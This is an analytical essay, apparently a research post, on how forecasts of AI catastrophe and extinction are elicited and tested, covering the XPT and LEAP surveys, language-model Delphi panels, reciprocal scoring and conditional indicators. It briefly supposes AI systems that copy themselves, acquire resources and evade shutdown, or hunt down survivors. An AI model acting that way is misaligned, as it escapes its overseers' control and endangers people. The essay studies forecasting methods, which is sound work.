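Seed questions about AI progress go out of date very quickly. The record 80% time horizon roughly doubled while LEAP's eighth wave was open, so the correct answer to a seed question about it would have changed within three weeks. Some experts will also know the answers already, especially staff at the companies that built the models. They would get high weights for having seen the results, which is little evidence of good judgement.

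Calibration scores also assume that the seed questions are independent, but AI benchmarks tend to rise together. With the correlation of 0.7 used earlier, 20 benchmark questions provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A single surprise, such as an unexpectedly good model, could push most of the true values above an expert's 95th percentile. The formula would treat this as many separate failures and reduce the expert's weight almost to zero, even though one mistaken belief caused them all.

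Skill on the seed questions may not carry over to other kinds of question. In the XPT, specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology. Seed questions about AI benchmarks would have given more weight to people who expect fast progress, whether or not they understood the dangers better. Many seed questions are also about past or present quantities, and Rowe and Wright cite research showing that experts are more useful for judging current levels than for predicting change.

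A better set of seed questions might mix benchmark results with adoption, company revenue, regulation and the outcomes of trials like METR's study of programmers. Organisers could ask about results due within a few months, so that nobody knows the answers yet. They could then identify people whose short-term forecasts about AI are badly overconfident, but not who is right about extinction. With a few dozen related questions, they might not be able to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

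### Language models as the panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) suggest replacing the experts in a Delphi study with language models. A three-round study with people typically takes three to four months, which is slow for a subject like AI. In their version, one model plays five experts with different written personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gets the same evidence and writes an estimate with reasons. A mediator model summarises the answers anonymously, and the personas then revise their estimates.

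The method estimates quantities that nobody can observe, such as the probability that an attacker with a certain AI model succeeds against a certain target. Lorenz and Fritz can't score those estimates, so they test the method indirectly. A reliable panel should be accurate on similar quantities with known values, and its estimates should improve as it gets more evidence. Failing either test would disqualify the method. They also look for agreement with human panels and for reasoning that uses the evidence, but count these as weaker support.

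The accuracy test used three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel saw the results of all but one AI agent and estimated the missing agent's success rate. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values for the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' results.

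This result is impressive, but the test measures how well experts fill gaps in known scores. An expert who knows how 19 agents scored, and roughly how good the 20th is, can estimate its score fairly well. On the CyberGym benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and forecasts of future AI usually require that kind of extrapolation. The accuracy test also used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether the mediator's feedback and the revisions helped.

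The panels used the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. Revealing the agents' names produced almost all of the improvement, while describing the benchmark alone made little difference. The models therefore relied heavily on prior knowledge of particular AI systems, which they won't have for a system that doesn't exist yet.

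The panels' uncertainty estimates were worse. The true value fell inside a persona's "plausibility range" between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, by Murray and colleagues, two panels had estimated the chance that someone with help from an AI model could develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of five percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 13. The two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. GPT-5.1 thus matched the first panel better than the second panel did, but its estimates must therefore have differed from the second panel's, and nobody knows which panel was right.

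The second study, by Barrett and colleagues, examined how AI might help ransomware gangs. The model panels were close to the human medians on probabilities, but less so on open-ended counts such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower figures than the human experts for ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the personas started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

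Being able to find and fix such a misunderstanding in an afternoon is an advantage over a human panel. But the researchers knew where to look because they had the human answers to compare with. Someone who used the method to avoid paying for a human panel wouldn't have those answers. Rewording questions only when the models disagree with people would also raise agreement without necessarily making the estimates more accurate.

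The models matched the human experts less closely on ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, while the human median was 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Human panels can rarely update with so little effort, though it will take decades to find out whether the new figures are more accurate.

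The five personas in a panel also aren't independent experts, because most of their agreement comes from using the same model. On the ransomware questions, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

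Language models are also trained on much of what human experts write, so they may repeat the experts' shared mistakes. If most published work underestimates how fast AI improves, a panel of models could closely match a panel of people and be wrong for the same reason. Organisers could test this by recording both panels' forecasts on questions like LEAP's before the outcomes can be known.

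## What can be tested when the outcome is decades away

Nobody can score a probability of human extinction by 2100 until 2100, which is too late to inform current decisions about AI. Even then, people could score it only if extinction had not occurred.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which extinction forecasts were better. Suppose some forecasters put the chance of extinction by then at 3% and others at 0.38%. They would have given survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1. With weather, hundreds of forecasts could show which of two such estimates is better, but here there is only one outcome to check. Researchers therefore have to test something else and hope that the results bear on the long-run estimate.

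### The estimates for 2100

The 3% and 0.38% are the XPT's median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Participants answered between June and October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the results in July 2023. The table shows these figures, taken from a post by FRI and Rose Hadshar, alongside newer ones from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

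| What people forecast | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 29 AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes a catastrophe, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
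| AI causes a catastrophe, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that extinction is hard to cause, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters. It suggests that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could hunt down survivors.

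People often confuse the XPT's estimates of extinction from AI with its estimates of extinction from any cause, which were 6% among experts in all fields and 1% among superforecasters. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, quoted 6% and 1% from memory as the AI figures in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The experts' estimate for AI was 3%, and it came from only 29 people.

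In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Panellists argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

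Nobody can combine the two LEAP estimates into an overall figure, because that would require the probability of each scenario, and FRI asked only what share of panellists would choose each one. The LEAP figures also don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, when the median was 12%. That median came from 30 AI specialists, many recruited through organisations concerned with existential risk, while LEAP's panel is much broader.

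### Months of argument and little agreement

FRI paid XPT participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, 2023) describes minimal convergence between experts and superforecasters after months of debate and millions of words. Their final estimate might have deserved more trust if the two groups had moved closer together after sharing their evidence.

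In their later journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and could do so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They report, as support, that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Several participants instead blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one described waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and another had wanted to set up calls. A reader commented there that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

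The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, better discussions and video calls. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

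Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median years of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

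### The record on short-term questions

Organisers could give more weight to people who have forecast well over two or three years. This would change the estimate for 2100 only if those people held different views from everyone else, and in the XPT they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

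A weak relationship could still exist. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 if the calculation included all 169 participants, or about 0.37 if it included only the 29 AI experts. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so overall accuracy may be a poor guide to judgement about AI.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this doesn't show that the experts' 3% is also better. Those questions were about how fast AI would improve, which is only part of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters',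 down from about nine times.

Other forecasters also have good records. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed to the forecasting group Samotsvety and to Metaculus, both of which gave higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. The Metaculus estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample, selected partly by which forecasters a blogger had noticed.

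Forecasts of harmful events could test judgement about harm more directly than forecasts of benchmark scores do. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by that year. This forecast can be checked fairly soon. But an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that kills 800 million, and skill at predicting the first may not carry over to the second.

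### Predicting other people's predictions

FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions due after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. FRI rewarded them for how accurately they predicted the others' answers, which it could score as soon as everyone had finished.

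Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring shortly before the tournament. In their version, organisers put very accurate forecasters in separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. They argue that if the teams can't communicate and don't know each other's starting views, the best strategy is to study the question and work out what other careful people would conclude. They cite an earlier experiment on short-term questions, in which people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted events directly. Nobody knows whether the result holds for questions about 2100.

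Reciprocal scoring risks rewarding conformity. Suppose a forecaster has found a good but unfamiliar argument that the risk is 10%, and expects the other team to answer 0.5%. If her pay depends on matching that team, she can expect to earn more by answering 0.5%. FRI also asked forecasters separately for their own forecasts, which would let her record the 10%, but nothing would reward her for getting it right. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

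In the XPT, people who predicted others' answers more accurately also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the most accurate fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts, each far below the median for the full group. FRI argues that this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if people who predict others' answers well also predict events well.

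Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is near the group's median can score well without any special insight, while someone with an unusual estimate will score badly. The journal article reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how high others' long-range estimates would be. They misjudged their colleagues' views, but they could still be right about AI.

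### Tying 2100 to an event due by 2030

A conditional question asks how much a person's long-run estimate would change if some nearer event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance that a certain warning sign, or indicator, will appear by 2030. If it appears, she would raise her estimate to 10%. Her answers also determine what she should believe if it doesn't appear, because the overall probability is an average of the two cases:

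P(catastrophe) = P(indicator) × P(catastrophe given indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(catastrophe given no indicator)

0.03 = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × *x*

*x* = (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.80 = 0.0125

Her estimate should therefore rise from 3% to 10% if the indicator appears, and fall to 1.25% if 2030 passes without it. If she keeps it at 3% because nothing has happened, she contradicts her earlier forecasts.

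By 2030, researchers can score the 20% and check whether she changes her long-run estimate as she said she would, but they still can't score the 10% or the 1.25%. Leaving her estimate unchanged wouldn't prove that she was stubborn, because the calculation assumes she learns nothing else relevant in the meantime. For example, the indicator might appear in the same year as a breakthrough in making AI safe.

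The table compares this example with two illustrations from FRI's collaboration between sceptics and worried participants, and a figure Karger gave in the interview.

| Example | Estimate now | Chance of the indicator | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster above | 3% | 20% | 10% | 1.25% |
| A worried participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| A sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
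| Sceptics, if evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.1% | About 1% | 1% | 0.09% (calculated) |

The worried participant's indicator is good news, so the estimate falls if it happens. The last row shows why a dramatic indicator may not be very informative. The sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found this ability in an AI model, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected their view to be almost the same in 2030.

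Good indicators are hard to find. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues used AI's score on a programming benchmark as an example, yet participants in the 2023 collaboration rarely treated progress in capabilities as a reason to change their minds about extinction. The evaluators' test in the table, one of the best indicators they found, would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. FRI points out that if one event could settle the argument, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

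In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of extinction by 2100. The new questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But the best of all the questions compared scored only 6.34%, on a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether the extinction will happen. That question concerned AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, so the warning would come only after a catastrophe.

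An event can also come close to meeting an indicator's criteria without meeting them. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had promised to change her estimate only if the answer was yes would have to ignore the suspension, even though it was nearly the same as the event in the question.

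LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios can be checked by 2030. If progress is rapid, FRI can ask the experts again and see whether their median is close to 10%. That would test whether they keep to their stated reasoning, though by then many might call the progress moderate.

### Whether the answers fit together

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other without waiting for the outcome. The forecaster in the worked example gave the indicator a 20% chance and catastrophe a 3% chance overall, so she could consistently give catastrophe at most a 15% chance if the indicator occurred. An answer of 20% would imply a 4% chance of both occurring, more than her 3% for catastrophe in all cases.

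The same rule applies to the XPT's follow-up survey. A superforecaster who gave both median answers, 0.225% for extinction and 1% for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, must give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%. An expert who answered 2% and 6% must give it at most 33%. FRI could compare these limits with each person's AGI forecasts, though the survey used its own definition of AGI and didn't specify what counted as extinction.

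FRI also asked about the total risk separately from its parts. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This may not be a mistake, because medians don't have to add up, FRI asked about pathogens in a separate survey that not everyone completed, and some people may have left room for causes that weren't listed. Finding real contradictions would require comparing each person's own answers. FRI took a step towards this in LEAP by dividing each respondent's AI risk by their total risk, a ratio that can exceed 100% only if the respondent has made an error.

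Passing these tests shows only that a forecaster has thought carefully about how the numbers relate. A person who gives every AI risk 0.01% and one who gives every AI risk 20% can both be consistent. In the XPT, people who estimated high risks from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that this reflects a general belief about how fragile the world is. Such a belief can make someone's answers consistent whether or not it is true.

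### One in a million or 0.0001%

A reliable estimate shouldn't depend on how the question is presented. But in FRI's experiment with college graduates, described earlier, giving examples of rare events and using a "1 in X" format made estimates almost a million times lower. An FRI employee, replying to readers in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

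That is a reasonable guess, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. If the wording changed experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, the change would far exceed the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%. Karger said in the 2024 interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

FRI could test how much the question format affects experts' answers by giving each format to a random half of a panel. A large difference between the halves would be strong evidence that many of the experts have no stable estimate. A small difference would be reassuring, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about whether the low answers came from the "1 in X" format or from the examples of rare events, so a good experiment would vary the two separately.

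### Whether to use the numbers at all

The case against using these estimates in policy is that nobody has shown they track the real risk. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly, and that extending the methods that work on short-range questions to distant ones is an open problem. Critics of long-range forecasting argue that accuracy quickly falls to the level of chance. If so, a median such as 0.38% is worse than saying "we don't know", because people will quote it as a measurement.

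Karger replies that decisions already depend on forecasts, whether or not anyone writes them down. Legislators deciding whether to hold a hearing on extinction from AI implicitly judge whether the risk is large enough to matter. If they state a number, opponents can ask where it came from and what would change it. Karger compares writing down these forecasts to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The comparison is only half convincing, because economists can learn from their errors when governments publish the actual inflation rate, whereas the outcomes of the AI forecasts are decades away.

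Researchers have already begun to use the estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the XPT as evidence about whether future technology could be dangerous enough to change the case for faster science, but warns that the forecasts aren't necessarily correct.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. With a population of 8 billion, it would save an average of 24 million lives if the experts' 3% is right, and about 3 million if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. A measure that costs a few billion dollars looks worthwhile on either estimate, so the government wouldn't need to know which was right. But if the superforecasters' figure were a million times too high, which the wording experiment makes conceivable, the measure would save an average of three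 lives.

The XPT's participants also agreed more about what to do than about the risk. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They apparently thought AI was getting too little attention even for a risk they put at 0.38%. One sceptic in the later collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

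A policymaker would probably learn more from the reasons behind these estimates than from the medians. Karger concedes that it is hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group of strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who describe how a disaster might happen. He and his colleagues also argued in 2022 that forecasters who can predict only one to five years ahead could still be very useful if governments adjust their policies with each new forecast. Governments would then need the long-run estimate only to decide whether the danger is worth watching, and would base most later decisions on forecasts that can be scored.
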